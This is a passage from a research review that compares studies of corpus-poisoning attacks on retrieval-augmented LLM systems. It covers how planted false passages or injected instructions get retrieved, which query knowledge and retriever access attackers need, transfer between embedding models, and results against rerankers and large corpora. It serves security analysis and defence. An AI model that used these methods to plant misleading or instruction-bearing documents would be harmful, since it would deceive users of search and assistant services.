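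How much the two versions of Contriever raise the average success of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. They hardly affect it when the attacker knows the exact query, because Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack took first place on every retriever. When the attacker knows the topic and inserts ten passages, mean exposure is 64 percent over all nine of their retrievers and 54 percent without Contriever. When the attack targets all topics at once, the mean is 22 percent with Contriever and 7 percent without it. The claim that a few dozen documents can take over a whole search system therefore depends largely on results from one family of retrievers.

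Contriever is vulnerable partly because of its training. It is the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO, and it ranks legitimate passages on that dataset about half as well as the others, which makes it easier for planted passages to outrank them. But Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO and ranks as accurately as most of the others, and ten planted passages were still retrieved for nearly every query on a known topic. The bigger problem seems to be that both versions give planted passages long vectors.

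In a 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues ran the original attack on Contriever and seven newer retrievers, six of them built on large language models. With 50 planted documents in NQ, exposure in the top 20 was 95 percent on Contriever, 21 percent on the next most vulnerable retriever, 5 percent on Qwen3 and zero on GTE.

Ben-Tov and Sharif counted about 61 million downloads of Contriever by August 2024, so some working systems presumably use it. But the two most downloaded of their nine retrievers, MiniLM (301 million) and aMPNet (193 million), were also the two hardest to attack.

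### What a worst-case test can show

A method's results with full access and no defenses are an upper bound on how well that method can work, since taking away access would not improve it. Li and colleagues describe this setting as an upper bound on how well an attack can work, which is wrong for attacks in general because someone may find a better method. With 100 passages aimed at all topics in MS MARCO, the original attack reached 1.4 percent of queries on E5 and 2.3 percent on Contriever-MS. The attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif reached 9.5 and 53.9 percent under the same rules.

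The low figures for newer retrievers need the same caution, because they may only mean that the attack was too weak. Qwen3 looks almost immune in the 2026 follow-up but rather vulnerable in Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic tests, where ten passages reached 43 percent. The follow-up used the older attack and general queries, while Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger attack and a narrower target. Neither study tested the stronger attack on Qwen3 with general queries, so these results don't show how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the target.

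Comparisons within one study are more dependable because the corpus, the attack and the number of passages stay the same. An operator could use them to choose a retriever. On a standard ranking score from 0 to 100, E5 gets 41.8 on MS MARCO and aMPNet gets 39.7. An operator who chooses E5 for those two points accepts an exposure of 70 percent instead of 27 percent when someone plants ten passages on a known topic. It would still be worth repeating the test on the operator's own corpus, and the next attack may work better against aMPNet.

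These studies also measure exposure for a dense retriever alone, whereas many commercial systems reorder the results before showing them. In those systems the top 100 may matter more than the top ten, because the retriever often passes about 100 candidates to the reordering stage. Ben-Tov and Sharif's ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly every held-out query on a known topic, on all nine retrievers. A reordering stage would therefore usually receive them, but these experiments do not test how it would rank them. Most of the optimized text is also gibberish, and simple filters catch much of it unless the attacker has designed it to evade them.

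### Moving passages from one retriever to another

Passages built to attack one retriever mostly fail against others. Zhong and colleagues built passages for Contriever that were retrieved for less than 0.5 percent of queries on Contriever-MS and for none on retrievers from other families. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues tried every pairing of seven retrievers, and the attack's success rate was 0.0 percent for most pairs. They suspect that the attack exploits details of how one model represents each token, which other models don't share.

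Fifty passages built for Contriever also failed against BM25, a lexical search method, which retrieved none of them for any NQ query. Zhong and colleagues also attacked BM25 directly, but this failed too, because a varied group of questions shares few words beyond common ones like "what".

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that related retrievers were an exception: their passages carried over within pairs such as Contriever and Contriever-MS, the two MPNet models, and E5 and Arctic, which was built on E5. The passages carried over better for known topics than for general queries. An operator who fine-tunes a public retriever on company documents may therefore still be exposed to passages built for the public version, though none of these studies tested that case directly.

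Poor transfer protects a service only if the attacker cannot work on its actual retriever. Applications with a well-known default retriever, like OpenWebUI, reveal which one they use. An attacker may not need the model's internal parameters. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) used only similarity scores to build strings of random-looking characters, each aimed at a single known query. Across 35 combinations of five retrievers and seven corpora, the typical string ranked first in 28. The corpora were small, with at most 57,600 documents, and the strings carried no message and transferred poorly to other retrievers. Building one string took up to 50,000 score readings, which is easy on a downloaded model but would be conspicuous on a live service.

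*TROPT* (2026), a framework for this kind of text optimization, extends the result to topics and to a commercial model. The test placed ten attack passages in the full MS MARCO corpus and used 62 held-out queries from the Harry Potter set. The attack succeeded for 72 to 76 percent of these queries, both on E5 and on text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model that OpenAI offers only online and whose parameters the attacker never saw.

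## Experiments that limit what the attacker knows

Most attackers in the full-access experiments had thousands of sample queries, and researchers varied the retriever and the attack much more than the attacker's information. Sung and colleagues instead used the same crude attack throughout, one that needs no optimization, and varied how many words of the query the attacker had seen.

### Two words, four words or the whole query

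The attacker plants five documents for each of 623 queries, 300 from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents. Each planted document combines the query words the attacker knows (none, two, four or all of them) with an unrelated instruction from a public test set. The retriever in this comparison is a hybrid of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older embedding method that learns from the corpus itself which words tend to occur together.

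A query word counts as usable if it has at least three letters, occurs in the corpus and isn't a common word such as "the". "Is the flu shot safe in pregnancy" has four usable words. SciFact's queries are scientific claims with an average of 8.3 usable words, and 162 of them have at least eight. For those 162 queries, two randomly chosen usable words, on average 19.9 percent of the query's total, were enough to put a planted document in the top ten 39.5 percent of the time. Four words, on average 39.7 percent of the total, were enough 89.5 percent of the time.

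Two words gave much higher exposure on NFCorpus, 84.8 percent, but its queries have only about 2.5 usable words each. An attacker with two words knows every usable word in 57.6 percent of the queries, and an attacker with four knows every usable word in 90.7 percent. Copying the whole query gave 91.0 percent exposure, hardly more than the 90.1 percent for four words, because few queries had any usable words left to add. In the insurer example, an attacker with two words knows half of the usable words in the flu question above, but knows the whole query if the user types "flu pregnancy".

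The share of query words the attacker knows does not predict exposure by itself either. For the 138 shorter queries left after removing the long ones from the SciFact totals, two known words were about 37 percent of the usable words and gave about 64 percent exposure. For the long queries, four known words were a similar share but gave 89.5 percent exposure. Shorter queries may differ from longer ones in other ways, but the number of matching words seems to matter as well as the share. A study that reports only one of these is hard to compare with others.

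This attacker also has an advantage over a real one, because every word it is given comes from the actual query. The experiment measures how much two correct words help the attack, but not how often an outsider would have them. Sung and colleagues also tried giving the attacker each query's rarest words, but identifying those requires word counts from the corpus, which an outsider would not normally have.

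### One query at a time or all of them at once

In the tests above, the only planted documents in the corpus were the five aimed at the query being tested, a setup Sung and colleagues call isolated contamination. They also ran a corpus-wide version in which the planted documents for all queries were in the corpus at once, 1,500 in SciFact and 1,615 in NFCorpus. In both versions the attacker copied the whole query.

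On SciFact, the hybrid retriever returned a planted document for every query under both isolated and corpus-wide contamination, so exposure does not distinguish the two conditions. However, the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3 percent in the clean corpus to 54.7 percent under isolated contamination and 41.0 percent under corpus-wide contamination. The average number of planted documents in the top ten rose from 5.0 to 6.3 between the two conditions, but only five addressed the query itself, and the others had been written for similar queries.

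This spillover can also hurt the attacker. When latent semantic analysis alone ranked NFCorpus, the number of planted documents in the top ten doubled from 3.6 to 7.2, but exposure to the ones written for that query fell from 82.4 to 80.5 percent because some of the attacker's documents displaced others.

With BM25 on NFCorpus, exposure to a query's own planted documents unexpectedly rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent in the corpus-wide version. If the scoring stays fixed, adding other documents can lower the rank of the query's five planted documents but cannot raise it. Sung and colleagues report that the scoring did stay fixed, and they do not comment on the rise.

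Increasing the number of documents per query, like widening the contamination, changed the other search results more than it changed exposure. A single document gave the hybrid retriever 100 percent exposure on SciFact and 88.9 percent on NFCorpus. Going from one document to five added only 2.1 percentage points of exposure on NFCorpus, but on SciFact it cut the share of queries that still had a relevant document in the top ten from 64.7 to 54.7 percent. One document is therefore enough for an attacker who only wants to appear in the results, but crowding out relevant documents takes more.

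Isolated contamination more closely resembles an attack on a few chosen questions. The corpus-wide version, in which planted text makes up more than a fifth of the corpus, is more of a stress test.

### A known query and access to the embedding model

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, first tested an attacker who uses nothing from the query. They chose 100 queries from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from a few thousand documents to the 8.8 million of MS MARCO, and planted one document per query. Each document contained an instruction for the language model to give a fixed answer whatever the question. The retriever, GTE-ModernBERT, never returned a planted document in the top five. With about 1,100 attempts, this suggests a true retrieval rate below roughly 0.3 percent for text and queries of this kind.

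In the next experiment, the attacker knew the exact query and could send texts to the embedding model and read back the embeddings, but still could not see the corpus or the model's parameters. With ten added tokens adapted to the query, the same document reached the top five for 94 percent of queries on average. On eight of the collections the figure was about 98 percent or higher. It was lower on the COVID-19 collection (88 percent), ArguAna (78 percent) and MS MARCO (74 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs).

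Chang and colleagues found no relation between the size of a collection and the attack's success. How closely the legitimate documents matched the query mattered more, which they measured by the similarity of the fifth-best legitimate document to the query. On MS MARCO, that similarity averaged 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 where it worked. On NFCorpus, it averaged 0.64, and the attack never failed. These results fit what the geometry predicts. However, the collections also differ in subject and query length, so comparing them is a weak test of whether size matters.

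Larger and commercial embedding models gave little protection. On a collection of finance questions, the attack's success rate was 100 percent on seven of eight models and 90 percent on the eighth, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. These figures probably rest on only ten queries per model, since every result that Chang and colleagues report in a related test on the same collection is a multiple of ten percent. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent.

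Preparing one document took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per query at OpenAI's prices. Those calls go to the company that sells the embedding model, so the insurer would see nothing unusual in its own logs.

The related test covered attackers who prepare a document on one embedding model while the target system uses another. Across the 56 mismatched pairs, the planted document still reached the top five about 61 percent of the time on average. The average was only 20 percent against OpenAI's model, but documents prepared on that model did well against most of the others. The white-box passages in the previous section mostly failed to transfer at all. Knowing the exact query probably explains much of the difference. In an example from Chang and colleagues, several of the added words come from the query itself, and any retriever can match those.

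### Whether repeating the query is enough

An attacker who knows the exact query could copy it into the document without any computation. The two studies seem to disagree about how well this works. When Sung and colleagues planted documents containing only the query, the small dense retriever BGE-small returned at least one of them in the top ten for all 623 queries. Chang and colleagues describe the gains from repetition as modest and report a retrieval rate of about 20 percent on ArguAna.

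Differences in corpus size alone can't explain a fall to 20 percent. Sung and colleagues used collections of a few thousand documents, while several of the others hold millions. But *PoisonedRAG* includes a test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, with five planted texts per question, each made of the question and a false passage that answers it. These texts filled 95 to 100 percent of the top five places, depending on the set of questions.

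The number of documents does not explain it either. In Sung and colleagues' hybrid tests, one copy of the query worked nearly as well as five, and Chang and colleagues had similar success with single documents when they repeated part of the *PoisonedRAG* experiment.

The text in the document besides the query matters much more. The table shows the percentage of planted documents that reached the top five with Contriever. The rows with five documents come from *PoisonedRAG*, and the rows with one come from Chang and colleagues.

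| Planted text | Documents per query | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passage alone | 5 | 48 | 99 | 36 |
| False passage alone | 1 | 56 | 100 | 46 |
| Query and an instruction | 5 | 73 | 99 | 75 |
| Query and false passage | 5 | 96 | 100 | 89 |
| Query and false passage | 1 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

Replacing the false passage with an instruction to the model lowers the score by 23 points on NQ and 14 on MS MARCO when the retriever, the corpus and the number of documents are held fixed. A dense retriever gives the whole document a single embedding. If a six-word query, the average length in MS MARCO, precedes an instruction of about 60 words on another subject, much of that embedding reflects the instruction. A false passage about the query's subject pulls the embedding toward the query instead. Chang and colleagues used an unrelated instruction of about that length in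 the tests where repetition did poorly.

Another likely cause of the ArguAna figure is that the attacker seems to have copied only the opening of each query. Chang and colleagues compared repetition with their own attack at equal lengths of up to 20 tokens, while ArguAna's queries are whole arguments that average 193 words.

Their experiment with an email assistant fits this explanation. They planted one email for each of ten questions about a real employee's archive. In four of the five tasks, copying the question into the email always got it into the top five results. In the remaining task, this worked 56 or 63 percent of the time, depending on the language model. The planted email was also less similar to the search query in that task than in the others.

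Adding unrelated text to a copied query does not always weaken the attack. When Sung and colleagues added an instruction, exposure on BGE-small stayed at 100 percent on SciFact and fell only to 98.8 percent on NFCorpus. Their test was easier for the attacker, with small collections, ten places to fill and five attempts per query. The retriever also matters, since Ben-Tov and Sharif's results with the same method varied widely between retrievers.

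Copying an exact query into a document is nearly enough to get it retrieved when the rest of the document is about the same subject, but is unreliable otherwise. This favors attackers who spread falsehoods over those who plant instructions for an assistant. It also qualifies the finding that text not adapted to a query is never retrieved. Chang and colleagues' own single false passages, without the query, reached the top five for 46 to 100 percent of questions. Whoever wrote them had to know the question to answer it falsely, so the passages were already adapted to its subject.

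### Knowing the question but not its wording

Real users rephrase questions. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier attacks built for exact questions, including *PoisonedRAG*, on paraphrases. The attacks lost a further 40 to 50 percent of their success in producing the false answer, a figure that covers retrieval and answering together. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered retrieval of their own documents by less than 10 percent on most collections, so some of the loss in *Confundo* may have come after retrieval. However, the two studies used different attacks and retrievers, so their results can't confirm this.

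An attacker who knows only the topic does much worse, at least in a large corpus. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, planted 40 or 60 documents made by the *PoisonedRAG* method and tested them on their target queries and on 5,000 other queries about the same topic. Exposure was 100 percent for the target queries. For the others, it was 90.8 percent in a corpus of 10,000 documents but 9.6 percent in one of 100,000. Exposure for Topic-FlipRAG, an attack designed to cover a topic, fell from 93.7 percent with 10,000 documents to 9.2 percent with 500,000.

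This result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that corpus size made no difference, because their attacker knew the exact query. A document matched closely to one query usually scores well above the k-th best legitimate document, and enlarging the corpus raises that threshold too little to matter. A document written for a neighboring question has a much smaller margin, and any legitimate document added to the corpus may outscore it. A large corpus therefore helps the operator more when the attacker's guess at the query is less precise.

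Sung and colleagues' results for two and four words come from small corpora. They would probably be lower in a corpus the size of MS MARCO, where far more legitimate documents contain the same two words. A small private collection, such as the insurer's leaflets, would not have that protection.

### Missing pieces

Neither Sung and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues used query logs to measure how often users repeat a question word for word. MS MARCO and NQ contain real search queries, but Chang and colleagues gave the attacker each query and counted it once. A document with 100 percent exposure for an exact wording may reach thousands of people if the question is common, or nobody if it is a long sentence that one person typed once.

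The experiment with two and four words also covered only the hybrid retriever. Sung and colleagues tested BGE-small, a dense retriever, only with complete queries. Dense retrievers also match synonyms, so counting shared words could understate what an attacker can do against them with a good idea of the subject.

Production search adds stages that could strengthen or weaken an attack. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search or reranking, in which a second model rescores the retrieved candidates, and they acknowledge that these might weaken their attack. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that a reranker weakens existing attacks considerably, but that an attack designed with rerankers in mind remains effective.

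Large systems also tend to search an approximate index, which checks only part of the corpus to save time. Chen and colleagues found that approximate search lowered exposure to Topic-FlipRAG's documents by 8.6 points with 500,000 documents and 17.4 points with a million, even for queries the attacker knew. Software that cuts documents into passages may also split a planted text, which could leave the copied query in one passage and the false claim in another. Hu and colleagues point out that many tests avoid this problem by using very short documents.

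Retrieving a planted document may not change the answer. Sung and colleagues did not generate answers, so they did not test this. In Chang and colleagues' repeat of *PoisonedRAG* on NQ, the retriever returned the single planted document for 99 percent of questions, and the language model, Llama-2-7B, gave the false answer to 58 percent.

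## Experiments in which the attacker must predict the queries

An attacker who has no sample of queries must invent some, usually with a language model, or target something other than queries. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test attackers who do not know what users will type, but each gives the attacker something that narrows the subject: a document, a topic, the corpus itself or the vocabulary of a specialized system.

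### One document written from a source

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who cannot see the retriever, the corpus, the answering model or any user query, and who can plant only one document. The attacker picks a legitimate document, such as a medical article, and has a language model write questions that different kinds of readers might ask about it. The planted document is a false version of the original, written to be retrieved for those questions. The attacker can test it only on substitute models.

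The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections: BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (notable world events). In each trial, they planted one document, submitted the question that the dataset pairs with the source document, and then removed the planted document. The attack never used that question. The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned five documents.

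In one version of the test, the attacker targets a single fact, and the test question asks about it. In the other, one planted document must be retrieved for questions about many facts in the source. An attacker targeting the insurer would know in the first version that members will ask whether the flu shot is safe in pregnancy, but not how they will word the question. In the second version, the attacker would know only that members will ask about something in the flu leaflet. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the planted document ranked in the top five.

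| Attack | One fact, BioASQ | One fact, FinQA | One fact, TiEBe | Many facts, BioASQ | Many facts, FinQA | Many facts, TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 89.7 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 69.6 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 92.5 |
| Zhong and colleagues, adapted | 66.0 | 66.8 | 98.3 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 92.6 |

The comparison includes no attacker who knows the test question, so it does not directly show how much exposure an attacker loses by guessing it. For a single fact, the loss is at most 24 percentage points on BioASQ and close to zero on FinQA and TiEBe, where the attack almost always succeeded. Not knowing which fact users would ask about reduced exposure much more, by about 36 points on BioASQ, 59 on FinQA and 10 on TiEBe. The loss may be smaller on TiEBe because questions about one news event resemble one another more than questions about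 one financial report do.

In the one-fact test, the older attacks used the same predicted questions as MIRAGE. PoisonedRAG's method, which copies a question into a false text, came within seven points of MIRAGE on every collection. In the test with many facts, it did slightly better than MIRAGE on two collections, and the adapted attack by Zhong and colleagues did better than MIRAGE on all three. An attacker who can predict the questions well therefore does not need an elaborate method to get a document retrieved.

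MIRAGE has a clearer advantage after retrieval. In the one-fact trials on BioASQ, when the retriever returned the attack's document, the answering model repeated the false claim 78.3 percent of the time for MIRAGE and 56.3 percent for PoisonedRAG. Over all 1,000 trials, including those in which retrieval failed, the attack success rates are about 59 percent for MIRAGE and 39 percent for PoisonedRAG.

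### How much the predicted questions add

Chen, He and colleagues also built the attack up one part at a time on BioASQ, for a single fact. A plain false rewrite of the source document reached the top five in 47.2 percent of trials. Organizing the text around the source's factual claims raised this exposure rate to 60.4 percent. Working predicted questions into the text and revising it to match them more closely raised the rate to 74.2 percent, and predicting questions from several kinds of readers, instead of generic ones, raised it to 80.3 percent. The last step made the document more persuasive, which lowered the rate to 75.7 percent.

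An attacker who predicted no questions would therefore have reached about 60 percent, three quarters of the peak. A false document about the right subject is already close to the questions people ask about it, as were the false passages in the previous section. The steps that used predicted questions added up to 20 points, 6 of which came from having better predictions rather than from having any. Each percentage is based on 1,000 trials and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gain from better predictions is probably real, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

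This breakdown covers only the collection on which the one-fact attack did worst. On TiEBe, copying predicted questions into a false text already gave 99.9 percent exposure, so better predictions could barely increase it.

When GPT-4o mini reworded the test questions, MIRAGE's exposure on BioASQ fell only from 75.7 to 74.3 percent. Chen, He and colleagues attribute this small drop to the variety of their predicted questions, but PoisonedRAG's method lost even less, falling from 69.6 to 68.9 percent. The attacks tested in *Confundo* lost much more to rewording, but they were built to match exact questions, which an attacker who never had the exact wording cannot do.

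### What the attacker knows about the subject

Chen, He and colleagues say the attacker in MIRAGE has no prior knowledge of user queries, not even of their topic, but their tests do not support the claim about the topic. Each trial uses a question that belongs to the document from which the attacker started, so the attacker always has the right subject and, in the one-fact version, the right fact. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's terms, this attacker "knows what" users will ask about. Xu and colleagues likewise place MIRAGE among attacks on a sampled query distribution.

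The researchers' measurements show that the predictions are good because they concern the right document. For a single fact, the cosine similarity between the held-out question and the questions predicted from its source averaged 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set of questions predicted from a different source. With many facts, the averages were 0.69 and 0.45.

This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants to spread a particular falsehood, because that attacker chooses the fact and cares only about users who ask about it. The attacker does not need the exact source document either, since starting from a paraphrase lowered exposure on BioASQ only from 75.7 to 72.6 percent. But the percentages apply only to users who ask about the chosen subject and do not measure how many users ask about it.

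The planted document also faced little competition in the main test, because the corpus contained only one correct document for each question and the retriever returned five documents. When Chen, He and colleagues added four more correct documents with different wording, both exposure and attack success fell. The answering model repeated the false claim in 63.0 percent of cases where the planted document was retrieved, down from 78.3 percent. The insurer's corpus might contain dozens of pages that answer the flu question.

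Hybrid search and reranking, two common additions to dense retrieval, made little difference. Exposure for a single fact was 73.8 percent with hybrid search and 72.6 percent with reranking. Changing the retriever did not stop the attack. In one test, documents built using an OpenAI embedding model as a substitute for the retriever BGE-M3 reached its top five results in 75.1 percent of trials.

### A topic and 40 documents

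Chen, Wang and Zhang, who found that older attacks lose most of their reach in large corpora, also built their own attack. Their attacker chooses a topic on which people seek advice, such as a health or personal finance question, and wants an assistant to recommend a particular product or solution. The attacker has no real queries, so generates 1,500 with a language model. The attacker then plants 40 documents, each covering a different group of similar queries.

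The researchers tested eight topics, with 5,000 separately generated queries for each. They also collected about 77 related queries per topic from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the benchmark collection BEIR. They describe these as real user queries, but crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions for that dataset. The table gives exposure in the top five, in percent, for a corpus built from Wikipedia.

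| Documents in the corpus | Model-written test queries | Collected test queries |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| 1 million | 78.1 | 67.8 |
| 2 million | 72.5 | 59.2 |

The attacker had not seen the test queries in either column of the table. The attack reached fewer of the collected queries than of the generated ones at every corpus size, and the gap widened from 7 to 13 points as the corpus grew. This may be because the attacker's queries and the generated test queries, both written by a language model, share habits of wording and emphasis that people lack.

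Chen, Wang and Zhang measured how widely the two sets of test queries spread over each topic and found them about equally varied, with the equivalent of 11.1 and 10.3 clusters per topic. Exposure still differed between the two sets. Equally varied sets can contain different questions, so a check of variety alone does not establish that invented queries are a good substitute for real ones.

Even so, 59 percent is high for an attacker who has never seen a real query on the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker, who had half the real queries on a topic and full access to the retriever, reached 27 to 79 percent with ten passages on retrievers other than Contriever. The two studies differ in corpus, number of documents and number of results, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In the largest corpus, the assistant promoted the attacker's choice for 24 percent of the collected queries and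 29 percent of the model-written ones.

The older attacks reached only 5 to 17 percent of the model-written queries with 500,000 documents. These figures are not very reliable, because Topic-FlipRAG with 40 planted documents scored 9.2 percent in tests with one answering model and 17.0 percent with another, and the answering model should not affect which documents the retriever returns.

Planting 60 documents instead of 40 raised exposure on collected queries by only about two percentage points. After the researchers removed half of the 40 documents at random, the remaining 20 still reached 60.8 percent of model-written queries in the largest corpus. An operator who finds and deletes half of such a set would therefore remove much less than half of the exposure.

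The attack also arranges its documents so that an approximate index is more likely to find them. Under exact search, this arrangement added less than one point, so nearly all of the exposure there came from matching the predicted queries. The arrangement added about nine points when the approximate index was set to search the least.

Requiring the texts to carry a message reduced their exposure, as in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. When the researchers dropped the requirement that every text tie its claims closely to the promoted product, exposure in the largest corpus rose from 72.5 to 88.2 percent, but the share of answers that promoted the product fell from 29.5 to 20.6 percent.

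Wikipedia may be an easy corpus for this attack because only a small part of it is about any one topic. Exposure on health topics was 48 percent among 2 million documents from PubMed, a database of medical research, and exposure on finance topics was 49 percent among company filings. But exposure on household and public safety topics was still 93 percent among texts from an environmental agency. All three figures are for model-written queries.

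In the main results, the attacker's retriever also apparently matched the target's, since Chen, Wang and Zhang describe a mismatch between the two as a separate test. When the target used either of two other retrievers, exposure in the largest corpus fell from 72.5 percent to 59.6 or 66.3 percent. The researchers changed one condition at a time, so an attacker who faced real queries, a specialized corpus and an unknown retriever together would probably do worse than in any of these tests.

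### The corpus in place of queries

In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) present an attack that uses no queries. They argue that an outsider can learn roughly what a corpus contains by searching it, but would find it harder to obtain other people's queries. Their attacker groups the corpus's documents by similarity and plants a nonsensical text for each group, with an embedding similar to that of the group's most central document. The attacker also has access to the retriever's parameters.

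The researchers tested the planted texts on all the test queries of three collections, none of which the attack had used. On Touché-2020, a collection of 382,545 arguments, they report a high success rate when planted texts made up 0.01 percent of the corpus, or about 38 documents. The attack succeeded less often on FiQA (finance questions) and Natural Questions.

Their definition of success is more lenient than exposure. An attack succeeds if a planted text ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document, wherever that document appears in the results. Success is easier on Touché-2020 because its queries have 19 relevant documents on average, against 2.6 in FiQA and 1.2 in Natural Questions. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the higher success rate on Touché-2020.

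A second experiment used both measures, and the results differed widely. On a set of MS MARCO queries with about 95 relevant documents each, the attack succeeded for 98 percent of queries by the lenient definition but put a planted text in the top ten for only 43 percent. On a collection of questions from Quora with 1.6 relevant documents per query, it succeeded for 4 percent by the lenient definition and put a planted text in the top ten for 32 percent. The lenient measure depends so much on the number of relevant documents that it is a poor guide to how often a user would see a planted text near the top.

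In that experiment, Li, Lupart and colleagues gave the attacker one document at a time, the one that ranked first for a test query. The attacker never saw the query but, as in MIRAGE, started with the right subject, because the query had selected the document. Across six sets of test queries, the planted text reached the top ten for 32 to 50 percent of queries, compared with 45 to 77 percent for an older method given the same documents. Neither experiment includes an attacker who knows the query. The planted texts also carry no message, so the study does not show how well a readable falsehood would rank under the same conditions.

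### A rule base with 60 entries

Queries can be much easier to predict in a specialized system, because its users have only a few things to ask. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated guard system in which a language model assigns drones and ground robots to gates. Before each decision, the retriever fetches the three most relevant of 60 rules. The attacker knows the embedding model and the structure of the rule base and can add rules, but cannot see the operator's commands.

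One planted rule, aimed at the average of the commands an operator might give, reached the top three for 17 of 20 test commands. With five planted rules, the attacker took an average of 2.65 of the three places. Solanki and colleagues call the attack query-agnostic and report "85 percent context corruption", which corresponds to exposure, not to the share of decisions that changed.

All 20 commands concern the movement or posture of guards at a few gates, and the planted rule uses the same vocabulary. The researchers do not describe a separate set of commands for building the attack, so it is unclear whether the test commands were held out. They also did not test an attacker who knows the commands, though they expect such an attacker to do better.

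A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62 to 97 percent. The small rule base also makes exposure easier. Each command returns three of the 61 rules, so a rule that matched no better than chance would appear for 5 percent of commands, and a legitimate but very general rule would probably appear for many more. The study does not report how often such a general rule appears, so it is unclear how much of the 85 percent came from the attack's design.

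### How model-written queries differ from real ones

Three of the four studies use a model or the researchers' judgment to represent what users would ask. The same problem arises in research on search evaluation, because developers often test a system on generated questions before it has any users.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from a university faculty's pages with 322 questions that 89 of the faculty's students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A student might ask only "Timetable?" where the model wrote a full sentence about administrative conditions. Every generated question could be answered from a single page in the corpus, but nearly half of the students' questions could not.

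The subjects also differed. Among the student questions answerable from a page, 25 percent were about the academic calendar page and 44 percent were about the three most requested pages. The top three pages accounted for only 15 percent of the generated questions. A person who knows the institution could easily guess those popular subjects, but a model that works through the corpus evenly would write most of its questions about other subjects.

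These differences affected retrieval. The right page was in the top five for 82 to 90 percent of generated questions but only 53 to 55 percent of the students' questions. Adding keyword search helped with the generated questions but not with the students' questions, which had few words to match. An attack could likewise look weaker on short questions than on long, specific test questions, although Kucia and Gawlik did not study attacks. Their evidence comes from one faculty and a survey. They also removed duplicate questions, so their data does not show how often students repeat the same wording.

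Language models also tend to use words that a searcher would not know yet. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, had eight models write 77,004 queries for 100 described situations, including one about a friend who may have caught mad cow disease. People typed phrases like "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a model's query mentioned prion disease and Creutzfeldt-Jakob. An automatic check flagged 7.4 percent of the meaningful concepts in the models' queries as belonging to the answer rather than the question. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with about two thirds of the flags.

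Such concepts appeared in 97 of the 100 situations, and no change to the instructions eliminated them. But they explained less than 2 percent of the variation in overall search results, so their average effect is small. An attacker who generates queries from a source document is probably more prone to this error, because the document supplies the expert terms. The error probably matters more against a lexical retriever than against a dense one.

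Some evidence suggests that generated queries resemble real ones. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.93 between the embeddings of generated and original queries for 100 Wikipedia articles, and mostly similar search results. As in the attacks above, the model did not have to guess the subject, because it started from the article that the original query was about. This result is compatible with the less favorable findings if models are good at guessing what someone might ask about a given subject, but worse at guessing which subjects people will raise and how briefly they will phrase their questions.

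### How often real queries repeat

People with the same need word it differently. The collection that Ma and colleagues used contains 10,835 queries from 263 crowd workers, who wrote each query after reading one of the 100 descriptions, without seeing any search results. After trivial differences such as capitalization were removed, 5,744 distinct queries remained, or about 57 per description. An attacker who knew what a person wanted would still face dozens of possible wordings, though some were clearly more popular than others.

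Traditional web searches can vary less because they are short. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an older analysis of about 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search engine. The queries averaged 2.4 words, and about 90 percent had fewer than five. The attacker who had two correct words in Sung and colleagues' experiment would have known most of a typical MSN query.

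Queries to AI systems are longer than traditional search queries. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a critique of the European Commission's plan for sharing Google search data, expects long queries to become more common as people use Google's AI mode. Longer queries are less likely to recur word for word, so attackers have more reason to target a topic than an exact question. However, the critique notes that many users may enter the same long query.

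Autocompletion, by contrast, steers people toward the same wording. In the search log behind *Qilin* (2025), a dataset from a single app, about half of all queries came from suggestions, only a third were typed unaided, and 6 percent came from the user's search history. *Qilin* contrasts this with general search engines, where most people type their own queries, so the proportions may not carry over to other services.

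Popular queries do recur. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) ran 55,393 queries from daily lists of trending Google searches. Only 32,608 were distinct, so about 41 percent were repeats. That rate is probably far higher than in ordinary traffic, since only popular queries made the lists.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) describes a log of more than 14 million search requests from AI agents, in which a few queries recur often and a great many appear rarely. An attacker who targets exact wordings could cover the common queries but not the rare ones, for which only a document that matches a whole topic has much chance of being retrieved. None of these logs shows what share of a service's traffic an outsider could have predicted, by wording or by subject.

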